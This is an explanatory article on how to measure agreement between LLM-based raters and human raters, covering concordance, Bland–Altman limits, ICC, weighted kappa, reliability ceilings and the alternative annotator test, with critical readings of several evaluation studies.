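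The statistics program MedCalc describes the coefficient as Pearson's *r*, a measure of precision, multiplied by a correction factor for how far the best-fit line lies from y = x. Reporting the two parts separately is more informative than reporting their product. Models A and B both have a coefficient of 0.8, but A's is a correlation of 1 times a factor of 0.8, while B's is a correlation of 0.8 times a factor of 1. But Models A and C have the same values for both parts, so the factor does not distinguish a harsh model from one that uses too little of the scale.

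An offset lowers the concordance coefficient more when the scores vary less. Suppose a model scores every text exactly half a point below the human score. If the human scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, concordance is 0.95. If the standard deviation is 0.75, concordance is 0.82. Because the formula squares the offset, scoring every text half a point too high has the same effect.

### The Bland–Altman plot

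Medical researchers faced the same problem when they compared a new instrument with an established one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, argued that correlation was misleading for this purpose. They offered a graph and simple calculations to show whether the two instruments agreed well enough for the new one to replace the old.

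A Bland–Altman plot shows the difference between each text's two scores (model minus human) on the vertical axis and their mean on the horizontal axis. The line y = x becomes a flat line at zero. A second flat line marks the mean difference, which is the offset. Two more mark the limits of agreement, which are 1.96 standard deviations of the differences above and below the mean difference. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of them fall between these limits.

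Tilting the plot this way makes the patterns easier to see. Model A's points form a flat row at −1. Model C's points fall in a straight line from +1 for the weakest explanation to −1 for the strongest, and this downward slope is how compression appears on this kind of plot. Model B's points have no overall slope because its scores spread as widely as the human scores.

If the differences were plotted against the human score instead of the mean, Model B's points would slope downwards by 0.2 per point, and the model would wrongly appear to compress. The human score seems the more natural choice because it is the reference, but it contains its own random error, which is subtracted when the difference is calculated. A text that people happened to overrate is therefore likely to have both a high human score and a negative difference. Bland and Altman returned to this mistake in a 1995 paper, *Comparing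 methods of measurement*. Using the mean of the two scores removes the false slope if both raters' scores have the same spread.

The limits of agreement can change which model looks better. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had six models mark answers to German law exams out of 100 and compared their marks with the average of three human reviewers, who did not know who or what had written each answer. On 15 answers written by AI systems, GPT-5.4-mini marked 0.5 points lower than the reviewers on average, but the differences had a standard deviation of 16.2, so its limits of agreement run from about −32 to +31. Gemini-3.1-Pro marked 18.2 points higher than the reviewers on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4, so its limits run from about +2 to +35. On a scatter plot, GPT-5.4-mini's points would be spread widely around y = x, while Gemini's would form a narrower band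 well above it, because its error is larger on average but more predictable.

Limits of agreement describe individual texts. The offset is less uncertain, with a standard error equal to the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of texts. On 30 answers written by people, some with AI help, Qwen3.5-397B marked 8.7 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 15.0. The standard error is 15.0 / √30 = 2.7, which gives a 95% interval of about 3 to 14 points, so the offset is unlikely to be due to chance. On 28 of the same answers, Opus-4.7 marked 2.1 points too low on average, with a standard error of 2.6, so its offset could easily be due to chance.

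### Intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of all variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the texts. It has two main versions. The absolute-agreement version counts a difference between the raters' average levels as unwanted variation:

ICC = *V*(texts) / [*V*(texts) + *V*(raters) + *V*(error)]

where each *V* is a variance estimated from the data. The consistency version leaves *V*(raters) out. For Model A and the human reference, *V*(texts) is 2.5, *V*(raters) is 0.5 and *V*(error) is 0. Absolute agreement is thus 2.5 / 3 = 0.83, and consistency is 1. An ICC reported without its version could therefore have ignored the offset completely.

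The absolute-agreement ICC behaves much like Lin's coefficient. Models A, B and C all score 0.83, and Model D scores 0.69.

### Quadratic weighted kappa

Cohen's kappa compares the agreement between two raters with the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Its basic form counts only identical scores as agreement, which suits categories better than ratings. Model A never gives the same score as people and has a kappa of −0.19. Model D matches them once and has a kappa of 0.09, although its scores are further from the human scores on average.

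Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. It is calculated as

κ = 1 − (observed mean squared difference) / (mean squared difference expected by chance)

Lin's concordance coefficient divides the same two quantities, so it equals quadratic weighted kappa when both use the same scores and treat the steps of the scale as equal. Models A, B and C therefore also have a kappa of 0.8.

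The conventions for interpreting that number, however, differ greatly. According to *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026), specialists in automated scoring generally consider a quadratic weighted kappa above 0.70 acceptable and one above 0.80 strong. MedCalc quotes a scale on which a concordance below 0.90 is poor. Model A, which scores every text a full point too low, would be comfortably acceptable in essay marking but poor in a laboratory.

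The choice of weights also changes kappa. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), two models rated the severity of errors in 60,568 AI answers on a nine-level scale. Kappa was 0.285 with linear weights, which count a two-level disagreement twice as much as a one-level disagreement, and 0.374 with quadratic weights.

Correcting for chance can make even small errors look large when nearly all texts get similar scores, because random pairs then differ very little. Partly for this reason, *Exposía* (2026), a study of feedback on academic writing, reports quadratic weighted agreement without the correction. But the uncorrected measure is even less sensitive to an offset. The largest possible squared difference on a 1–7 scale is 36, so with the usual weights Model A loses only 1/36 and gets 0.97.

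### Why the offset needs its own line

*Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) surveyed how 24 papers measured agreement between LLMs and people. For graded scores, the papers tended to report several correlations. The survey recommends weighted kappa or a similar coefficient for 1–5 ratings, but its analysis of pass/fail judgments shows why such a coefficient is not enough.

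In one of Rao and Callison-Burch's examples, people pass 50 of 100 texts and a model passes 60. They agree on 40 passes and 30 fails. The correlation between the two sets of verdicts is 0.408 and Cohen's kappa is 0.400. The model's leniency changes kappa by only 0.008. If the two raters exchanged verdicts, so that people passed 60 texts and the model 50, both coefficients would stay the same, so neither can show whether the model is strict or lenient. Rao and Callison-Burch say this is often the most useful thing to know. They recommend publishing the full table of counts, with false passes and false fails in separate cells.

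For ratings on a longer scale, the signed offset serves the same purpose. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* and *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) both report each model's offset and weighted kappa. The latter also reports the mean absolute error and the standard deviations of the model's and the human scores. It considers a model well aligned with human raters only if kappa is near 1 and the offset is near 0. Together, these numbers provide most of what a reader would look for in the scatter plot.

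If a paper doesn't report an offset, comparing Spearman's rho with Krippendorff's alpha can help show whether there is one. A high rho with a low alpha suggests that raters rank answers similarly but score them at different levels. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, calculated both coefficients for three models that scored 200 samples on each of several measures. The two were nearly identical, even on measures where agreement was low, so the models mostly disagreed about how the answers ranked.

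### Order and level in real data

Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCIRCA*, report an extreme gap between order and level. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to find errors in 52 AI-written summaries of hospital records. It flagged 262, and a human annotator upheld only 39 of them. The two sets of error counts had these values:

| Statistic | Value |
|---|---|
| Spearman's rho | 0.768 |
| Pearson's *r* | 0.511 |
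| Lin's concordance | 0.103 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.105 |
| Mean difference (model minus human) | +4.3 errors |
| Limits of agreement | −25.7 to +34.3 |

The plotted values are error counts, not quality scores, so points above y = x are summaries the model judged more harshly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model is useful for ranking summaries but nobody should rely on its error counts.

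The annotation procedure weakens even the evidence that the model and the annotator rank summaries similarly. The annotator could only remove errors from the model's list, so the human count could never be higher than the model's, and every point had to lie on or above the line. The model flagged nothing in 34 summaries, so their points all overlap at zero for both raters. Part of the high rank correlation is therefore built into the procedure. The differences are also far from normally distributed, which is why the calculated lower limit of agreement, −25.7, is an impossible value.

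The model flagged 100 errors in one summary, and the annotator upheld 5 of them. Without this outlier, the mean difference would fall from 4.3 to 2.5 errors per summary. The outlier also explains why Pearson's *r* is so much lower than Spearman's rho.

In the German law study, the choice of grading model hardly affected the ranking of AI systems but greatly affected how many answers passed. Five models ranked twelve systems almost as GPT-5.4-mini did, with Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. With a pass mark of 50 out of 100, pass rates ranged from 58% for Opus-4.7 to 88% for Qwen3.5-397B. After Nagl and colleagues subtracted each model's offset from its marks, the six pass rates ranged from 46% to 62%, about half the original spread. But Gemini-3.1-Pro went from the second most lenient model, at 74%, to the strictest, at 46%.

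Nagl and colleagues chose several statistics because each can reveal a problem that the others don't. They use correlations because the benchmark's purpose is to rank systems, and mean absolute error because a model's marks can correlate well with human marks even when a constant offset puts them far apart. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on whether an answer passes. On the 30 answers written by people, GPT-5.4-mini had a correlation of 0.76 and a kappa of 0.60. Its offset was almost exactly zero, so its average mark was about right, but its individual marks differed from the human ones by an average of 10.8 points, which is the mean absolute error.

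The ICC among the human reviewers was 0.63 for one reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three. On a typical answer, the highest and lowest human marks were 23.9 points apart, so an error of 11 points is not unusual by human standards.

The main test of whether a model could replace a reviewer leaves out one reviewer at a time and checks whether the model's marks are about as close to the remaining reviewers' marks as the omitted reviewer's were. A model passes if it succeeds for at least half of the reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini succeeded for three of five on answers written by people, but for none on answers written by AI systems, despite an offset of only half a point. The result is tentative with five reviewers, but it shows that a model can have an average close to the reviewers' and still be a poor substitute for one of them.

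A model that ranks answers much as humans do can, however, also score them at a similar level. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers for accuracy against reference answers, giving full, partial or no credit. Thirty-six models had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human experts. Of those, 27 also had a kappa no more than one standard deviation below 0.801, the human experts' average kappa among themselves.

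Han and colleagues take this as evidence that correlation alone is insufficient. The principle is correct, but their results support it only weakly. All nine models that failed the second test had correlations of 0.823 or lower, and all 27 that passed had at least 0.826, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same models. Their most striking example, a model with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of only 0.45 because it scores too low, is hypothetical.

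Correlation and kappa differ for a few of the weaker models. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B both had correlations of about 0.67, but their kappas were 0.53 and 0.62, respectively. The results table has no offsets, so we can't tell whether Qwen was too harsh, too lenient or wrong in some other way. The two measures were probably so close in most cases because the task left little room for severity. It gave raters a reference answer and three possible scores, which constrain them much more than a request to rate clarity from 1 to 7.

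## What did the test on informativeness and clarity find?

Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated well with those of trained students, and judged from their scatter plots that ChatGPT usually gave lower scores. They presented the study in Turin in May 2024. The model they tested, gpt-3.5-turbo from May 2023, is long out of date, so its scores are little evidence of how current models would rate.

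### The explanations and the prompts

The study used 100 explanations from each of three datasets. In e-SNLI, which covers logical reasoning, each explanation gives the reason one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In LIAR-PLUS, the explanations justify truth ratings of political statements. In Latent Hatred, they spell out the implied meaning of implicitly hateful tweets. The human reference for each explanation was the mean of three trained students' scores, and ChatGPT's score was the mean of three calls.

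The high-scoring example in each prompt had a 6 for informativeness and a 5 or 6 for clarity, so no prompt included an example of a 7. The examples for LIAR-PLUS look like mistakes, because neither explanation has anything to do with its statement. One pairs a statement about a governor's income tax cut with an explanation about Medicare funding, scored 6 on both dimensions. The other pairs a statement about an environmental permit with an explanation about a volunteering charity, scored 3 and 2. ChatGPT's scores for this dataset were still among the closest to the human ones, so the examples may not have mattered much.

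### Correlations on the three datasets

The six scatter plots show these correlations:

| Explanations | Informativeness, *r* | Informativeness, rho | Clarity, *r* | Clarity, rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning (e-SNLI) | 0.856 | 0.849 | 0.760 | 0.750 |
| Misinformation (LIAR-PLUS) | 0.866 | 0.668 | 0.860 | 0.634 |
| Hate speech (Latent Hatred) | 0.670 | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.502 |

The paper's text gives the highest correlations as 0.888 for Pearson and 0.849 for Spearman. No plot shows 0.888, and the plot with the Spearman correlation of 0.849 has a Pearson correlation of 0.856, so 0.888 is probably a misprint.

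Correlations were lowest for hate speech. For informativeness, the 95% interval for *r* is about 0.55 to 0.77 on hate speech and 0.79 to 0.90 on logical reasoning, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Huang and colleagues attribute the lower correlations to the narrow range of scores, which they say arose because the explanations were short.

Clarity had lower correlations than informativeness on every dataset, although the difference in *r* was only 0.006 on the misinformation dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that the definition of clarity is ambiguous. If so, people should also have trouble judging clarity consistently, and the study's later comparison test gives some evidence that they do.

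### Two, three and seven levels

To find out on which scales ChatGPT rates like humans, Huang and colleagues sorted the 1–7 scores into two levels (below 4, and 4 or above), three levels (with cuts at 3 and 5) and seven whole-number levels. They then counted how often ChatGPT's score fell in the same level as the human one.

They measured ChatGPT's performance with the weighted F1 score. For each level, F1 combines the share of ChatGPT's assignments to that level that were correct with the share of the level's texts that ChatGPT identified. The weighted score averages F1 across all levels according to how many texts each contains. A perfect score is 1. As a baseline, they calculated the score a rater would get by giving every text the most common level. The table shows ChatGPT's score first and the baseline second.

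| Explanations and dimension | Two levels | Three levels | Seven levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning, informativeness | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.10 |
| Logical reasoning, clarity | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.16 |
| Misinformation, informativeness | 0.97 / 0.88 | 0.84 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.32 |
| Misinformation, clarity | 1.00 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.50 |
| Hate speech, informativeness | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.87 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.28 |
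| Hate speech, clarity | 0.95 / 0.96 | 0.81 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.23 |

The best F1 score falls from 1.00 with two levels to 0.58 with seven, and Huang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performs well only on coarse scales. But the baseline falls even faster, so ChatGPT's average lead over it grows from 0.11 with two levels to 0.17 with three and 0.24 with seven. ChatGPT always gave its scores on a 1–7 scale, so the test does not show how it would have rated if asked for a simple high or low. With seven levels, two scores that differ by a fraction of a point can fall in different levels and count as a complete miss.

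The two-level results are strong mainly because most explanations were good. The paper also reports the root mean square error (RMSE). With only two levels, the square of the RMSE is the share of explanations that ChatGPT put in the wrong level. By this calculation, only about six of the 100 misinformation explanations were low in clarity, and ChatGPT identified all of them. About three of the hate-speech explanations were low in informativeness, and about three were low in clarity. ChatGPT put about four hate-speech explanations in the wrong level for informativeness and about six for clarity, so rating them all as good would have produced fewer mistakes.

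The few bad explanations probably also explain why *r* is about 0.2 higher than rho on misinformation, for both informativeness and clarity. On logical reasoning, where about a quarter of the explanations scored low, the two coefficients are nearly equal.

### Did ChatGPT score lower than the students?

The plots have the human score on the vertical axis and ChatGPT's on the horizontal, so under-scored explanations are above the line y = x. Huang and colleagues report that ChatGPT underestimated quality in most cases, "especially for the informativeness of all three datasets". In the same sentence, they name two exceptions, clarity on logical reasoning and informativeness on hate speech. The second exception contradicts the claim about all three datasets, so ChatGPT under-scored in either four or five of the six plots, depending on which is right. It is also unclear whether ChatGPT's scores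 in the exceptions were too high or about right.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives the mean difference between model and human scores. The appendix has the prompts, pictures of the crowd workers' instructions and detailed results of the comparison test. The mean difference would have been easy to calculate and precise enough to settle the question. If the differences had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the standard error of their mean over 100 explanations would be 0.08, and even a mean difference of 0.2 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

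The seven-level errors do at least limit how large the offset could be, because an average error can never exceed the RMSE.

| Explanations and dimension | ChatGPT's RMSE | RMSE of always guessing the most common score |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning, informativeness | 0.99 | 1.39 |
| Logical reasoning, clarity | 0.89 | 1.81 |
| Misinformation, informativeness | 0.79 | 1.41 |
| Misinformation, clarity | 0.66 | 1.26 |
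| Hate speech, informativeness | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Hate speech, clarity | 0.95 | 0.86 |

After rounding to whole numbers, ChatGPT's scores were therefore less than a point too low on average, and possibly much less.

On hate speech, ChatGPT's scores were further from the human ones than a constant guess would have been, despite correlations of 0.67 and 0.64. A rater with those correlations would have been closer than the guess if its scores had the same average and spread as the human scores. ChatGPT's scores must therefore have been too high or too low on average, spread too widely, or both. If they had the same spread as the human scores, their average must have been off by at least about 0.6 points on both dimensions. This estimate is rough because the errors come from rounded scores and the correlations probably don't. It also doesn't show whether the scores were too high or too low, and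 informativeness on hate speech is one of the two exceptions that Huang and colleagues name.

The under-scoring claim is plausible, since a consistent shift is easy to see on a plot. But the claim is based on one model and one set of prompts, the size of the shift is unknown, and the only description of where it occurred is inconsistent. Many explanations also had human scores near the top of the scale, which left the model little room to score them higher and could account for part of the gap.

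### Comparing two explanations

People often find it easier to say which of two texts is better than to score each one. Huang and colleagues therefore tested whether ChatGPT could compare explanations in pairs. They grouped the pairs by the difference between their human scores, from one point to six, and took up to 100 pairs from each group. ChatGPT and the trained students then judged which explanation in each pair was more informative or clearer, with "neutral" as a third option. The researchers counted the explanation with the higher human score as the correct answer.

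Averaging the published F1 scores over the different gaps gives these results:

| Explanations | Informativeness, students | Informativeness, ChatGPT | Clarity, students | Clarity, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Misinformation | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Hate speech | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Huang and colleagues report that ChatGPT was 4.63 percentage points behind the students on informativeness and 3.06 points ahead on clarity. The students had an advantage because the correct answers came from their own earlier ratings. They still did worse than ChatGPT on clarity, which suggests that their clarity judgments were unstable. When two explanations differed by only one point, the students' F1 score was lower for clarity than for informativeness on all three datasets. This supports the idea that clarity was poorly defined, so some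 of the weaker clarity correlations may be due to the human ratings used as the reference.

The logical-reasoning results are harder to trust. When two explanations differed by five points in informativeness, the students' F1 score was only 0.37, while choosing among the three answers at random would give a weighted F1 of about 0.4. People who rated one explanation near the top of the scale and another near the bottom should easily be able to say which is more informative.

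The wording of the question may explain ChatGPT's deficit on informativeness. In the prompt for this comparison, shown in the appendix, the final question defines informativeness as relevance to understanding why a tweet would seem hateful, but the logical-reasoning items contain no tweets. Huang and colleagues state that the students received the same information as ChatGPT, so the error could have confused both. The deficit is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT judges informativeness worse than people do.

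### Prompts with similar examples

In their last experiment, Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed examples in the prompt with the explanation most similar to the one being rated, together with its human scores. They took the examples from one half of each dataset and tested ChatGPT on the other. They measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, a program that converts sentences into lists of numbers that can be compared.

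The new prompts improved comparisons, raising F1 by an average of 5.13 percentage points for informativeness and 14.50 for clarity. The gains were largest on the misinformation dataset, while informativeness comparisons got worse on the other two. Ratings on the seven-level scale also got worse, with RMSE rising in all six cases by between 0.01 and 0.61 points. The abstract lists similar examples among the methods that improve agreement with people, which is true only for comparisons. Ratings may have got worse because the fixed examples showed ChatGPT both a good and a bad explanation, which gave it a sense of the scale, whereas a similar example shows only one part of it.

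For clarity on logical reasoning, the published figures imply an RMSE of 1.61 with the original prompt on half of the data, compared with 0.89 on all 100 explanations in the first experiment. The smaller test set, which Huang and colleagues give as the reason for such differences, cannot fully explain this one. Even if ChatGPT had made no errors on the other half, the RMSE for the full set would be 1.61 / √2 = 1.14. The two experiments must have used different ratings, and the change between them was larger than the effect of the new examples.

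### Newer models and other explanations

A larger study published the same year found a similar difference between dimensions. In *ACORN*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of 3,500 explanations for answers to commonsense questions. They chose 28 crowd workers through a qualification test and trial rounds, and each explanation was rated by five of them. Two of the criteria resemble informativeness and clarity. One is how much new information the explanation adds in support of the answer, rated on four levels, and the other is whether the explanation is well written, rated yes or no.

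| Rater | New information, rho | Well written, rho | Average of all eight criteria, rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023) | 0.611 | 0.409 | 0.622 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.691 | 0.515 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.714 | 0.611 | 0.715 |

All three models agreed with people less about whether an explanation was well written than about how much new information it added. People also agreed with one another less about the writing, with an alpha of 0.365 compared with 0.442 for new information. The question about writing was also yes-or-no, which produces many ties and can lower rho. The newer models did clearly better than GPT-3.5, so the correlations in the Huang study probably understate how well later models could do.

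Brassard and colleagues published average human scores but no average model scores, so the difference between the two is unknown. When they replaced one of the five human raters with a model, agreement (alpha) on the overall rating of one to five stars fell from 0.613 to 0.561 with GPT-3.5 and rose to 0.624 with GPT-4o. A large difference in average scores would normally lower alpha, so GPT-4o probably did not score much lower than people. The drop with GPT-3.5 could come from harsher scores or from more random disagreement.

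They recommend against replacing human raters completely. Two people's ratings combined with a model's had a correlation of 0.83 with the verdict of all five people, compared with 0.89 for three people's ratings without a model.

A model's average scores can also match people's for one kind of explanation and differ for another. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a small Mistral model and 38 people. All of them rated explanations of how a program had sorted iris flowers into two species, scoring five statements about matters such as usefulness and trust from 1 to 5. For explanations that listed the importance of each measurement, GPT-4o's average did not differ significantly from people's on any statement, while Mistral's differed on four. For explanations that pointed to similar flowers, GPT-4o's average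 differed on four statements and Mistral's on none.

These tests treat 38 calls to the same model as 38 separate raters. GPT-4o gave almost the same answers each time, so the calls provide little evidence of how it would behave with another prompt or other flowers. The study used only six flowers.

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on score levels. Fourteen models and 216 people rated explanations of why a streaming service had recommended a film. A language model had written the explanations from different sets of information, and the raters scored them on six dimensions from 1 to 5. The table shows average scores across all six dimensions for the five kinds of explanation that people rated.

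| Information given to the writing model | Human mean | Model mean | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay reader, aim of transparency | 3.629 | 3.548 | −0.08 |
| Lay reader, viewing history, aim of transparency | 3.573 | 3.539 | −0.03 |
| Lay reader, viewing history | 3.495 | 3.474 | −0.02 |
| Viewing history only | 3.494 | 3.584 | +0.09 |
| The recommender's actual reasoning only | 3.118 | 2.608 | −0.51 |

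The models gave lower scores than people did in four of the five cases, but three of those differences are tiny. The average offset is −0.11, and nearly all of it comes from the last row. The explanations in that row were the shortest, usually a single sentence, and both people and models ranked them last.

An overall average can also hide that models score above people on some dimensions and below them on others. People gave their highest scores, 3.78 on average, for whether an explanation would help them notice a wrong recommendation. The models averaged below 3 on that dimension. But they averaged 4.17 for whether the explanation helped the reader understand the recommendation, which is higher than the human average on any dimension. The comparison is inexact because the models' averages cover 18 kinds of explanation and the human averages cover only five. Still, the models seem to have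 been lenient about whether an explanation helped the reader understand, which is close to what Huang and colleagues called informativeness, the dimension on which they thought ChatGPT was especially harsh.

Among the models, Google's Gemma gave the highest scores, and MiniMax and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the lowest. Small models gave higher scores on average than large ones. Increasing the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, from 0 to 0.3 raised the average score Cogito gave by 0.42 points. That is larger than four of the five offsets in the table.

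The models agreed with people less than in the Huang study. The closest model, Grok, reached an alpha of 0.446 and a Kendall's tau of 0.409. Tau is a rank correlation based on how many pairs of texts two raters put in the same order, and it is usually lower than Spearman's rho for the same data. The human ratings were also much less consistent. Wardatzky and colleagues report alphas between 0.043 and 0.111 for their participants, lower than the 0.139 that led Huang and colleagues to discard their crowd workers' ratings. Each explanation had about 17 human ratings, so the averages are more dependable than any one person's score. The participants were judging films recommended to someone else, and may have disagreed partly because they had different tastes.

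## How high must the correlation with human raters be?

Human scores contain random error that no model can predict, so a correlation of 1 is the wrong target. If a rater would give the same explanation a 5 on Monday and a 6 on Tuesday, even a model that measured the explanation's quality exactly could not match both scores. A correlation of 0.7 can be close to the best possible result on one dataset and mediocre on another, depending on how consistent the human ratings are.

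### How human error limits the correlation

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between texts, not from error. Random error makes scores spread more widely, but it doesn't make them rise and fall with another rater's. In the formula for Pearson's *r*, it leaves the covariance at the top unchanged and increases the standard deviations at the bottom, so the correlation shrinks. This effect is known as attenuation:

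observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of model scores × reliability of human scores)

The true correlation is the one that both sets of scores would have without random error.

Averaging several people's scores cancels some of the error. If one rater's scores have reliability *R*₁, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of *k* raters:

*R*ₖ = *kR*₁ / [1 + (*k* − 1)*R*₁]

If a single rater has a reliability of 0.4, the mean of three raters has a reliability of 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67. A model with no random error and a true correlation of 1 would correlate with that mean at √0.67, or about 0.82. The table shows this maximum for other cases.

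| Reliability of one rater | Ceiling with 1 rater | 3 raters | 5 raters | 10 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, had three trained people rate each of 60 AI-written interpretations of interview excerpts. One person's ratings of how well the interpretations preserved nuance had a reliability of 0.492, and the mean of three people's ratings had a reliability of 0.744, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. Even a perfect model's correlation with that mean could reach only about 0.86.

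In the Huang study, the alphas of 0.721 for the students and 0.743 for ChatGPT can serve as rough estimates of the reliability of a single rating. The mean of three ratings would then have a reliability of about 0.89 for the students and 0.90 for ChatGPT, so the correlation between their means could be at most about 0.89. ChatGPT's correlation with the students was close to that limit for informativeness on misinformation (0.866) but well below it for clarity on hate speech (0.636). The limit was probably lower for hate speech, though, because most scores were close together.

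Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling gives an estimate of the true correlation. The estimate can be too high if people and the model make the same mistakes, because the formula treats only unrelated errors as noise. If both give longer explanations higher scores regardless of content, that shared bias raises the correlation. Bavaresco and colleagues warn that models and people can appear to agree because of shared biases like this.

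### Comparing the model with one more person

A more practical standard is how well another qualified person would agree with the same human reference. Many studies instead report the model's correlation with the mean human score alongside the average correlation between pairs of people. These numbers aren't comparable, because the mean contains less error than one person's scores, which raises the model's correlation.

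If raters differ only by random error, the attenuation formula gives √(*R*₁ × *R*ₖ) as one person's expected correlation with the mean of *k* other people. The following values assume a single-rater reliability (*R*₁) of 0.4.

| Comparison | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| One person with one other person | 0.40 |
| One person with the mean of two others | 0.48 |
| One person with the mean of three others | 0.52 |
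| One person with a mean of three that includes their own score | 0.77 |
| A perfect model with the mean of three people | 0.82 |

A model exactly as error-prone as one person would correlate with the mean of three people at 0.52. Comparing that figure with the correlation of 0.40 between pairs of people would wrongly make the model seem better than a person.

In a leave-one-rater-out comparison, researchers set aside one person's scores, average the other people's scores, and compare both that person's scores and the model's with the average. They repeat this for each person. Both comparisons use the same average, which includes scores from neither the person nor the model.

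Including a person's own score in the mean creates the opposite problem. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated an "upper bound" for models by correlating single human ratings with the combined ratings of the same people. With three raters, this measure would be about 0.58 even if their scores were unrelated, because each person supplies a third of the mean. On one set of news summaries, rated for informativeness and three other dimensions, the human raters had an alpha of only 0.11 but an upper bound of 0.62. That bound mostly reflects the correlation of each person's scores with themselves, so GPT-4o's correlation of 0.59 doesn't show that it did almost as well as possible. A model can also exceed the bound, since it may have less random error than a single person. GPT-4o did so on AI-written recipes, with a correlation of 0.78 against a bound of 0.65.

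### Two studies of professional judgment

Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, asked 16 practising managers and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to rate AI-written advice on ten business decisions. They scored the advice from 1 to 5 on four dimensions, including how well it was justified and how easy it was to act on. The model's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean ratings, while the average correlation between two managers was 0.158.

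These numbers exaggerate the model's advantage. By the formulas above, one manager should correlate with the mean of the other 15 at about 0.34. The model's correlation with the panel was still about twice that, so averaging probably doesn't explain all of its advantage. But Ozturk Birim and colleagues go too far in concluding that the model agreed with the panel more consistently than any manager agreed with another. Correlations between managers ranged from −0.24 to 0.88, so at least one pair agreed more closely than the model did with the panel.

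The managers' low agreement is partly due to a narrow range of scores, since their averages on the four dimensions were all between 4.45 and 4.66. The correlation of 0.715 uses 40 points, but these come from only ten decisions, and the four scores for each decision are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 40. Within single dimensions, the correlation ranged from 0.530 for actionability to 0.915 for justification. The model also scored the advice about a point lower than the managers did, which these correlations do not show.

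Hasan, Epstein and colleagues ran a full leave-one-rater-out comparison in *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026). The scores measured how well clinicians and students empowered simulated patients, gave explicit information and showed empathy. The human raters were the actors who played the patients and four observers who watched recordings. GPT-5.4 read only the transcripts.

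The model's Pearson correlation with the human mean was 0.759. The five human sources had correlations of 0.625, 0.642, 0.680, 0.806 and 0.825 with the mean of the others, so the model ranked third of six. The Spearman–Brown formula suggests that the model had an advantage of about 0.01 because it was compared with the mean of five sources, while each human source was compared with the mean of four. Against the mean of the same four observers, the model's correlation was 0.719 and the actors' was 0.680.

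This is good evidence that the model's overall scores were about as useful as one person's, with two qualifications. Hasan and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 from ten combinations of model and reasoning setting, partly for its low average error, and then used the same results as evidence of its quality. Testing it on new conversations would avoid favouring a set-up that happened to suit the original ones. The model's correlation for explicit information was also only 0.426, a weakness that the overall score doesn't show. Hasan and colleagues don't report the human raters' leave-one-out correlations for each skill, so people may have found this one hard to judge too.

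### The alternative annotator test

Leave-one-rater-out correlations show how a model compares with human raters, but not whether a difference is due to chance. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human raters and about 50 to 100 texts.

1. Set aside one person. For each text, measure how far that person's score and the model's score are from the remaining people's scores. For numerical ratings, the distance is the root mean square error.
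2. Count how often the model is at least as close as the person, and how often the person is at least as close as the model. Ties count for both. The two shares are the "advantage probabilities".
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly greater than the person's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows the model to do slightly worse because it costs less.
4. Repeat this for every person, and correct the results for the number of tests, since more tests create more chances of a false success.
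5. Calculate the share of people for whom the model succeeds. If it is at least half, the model passes.

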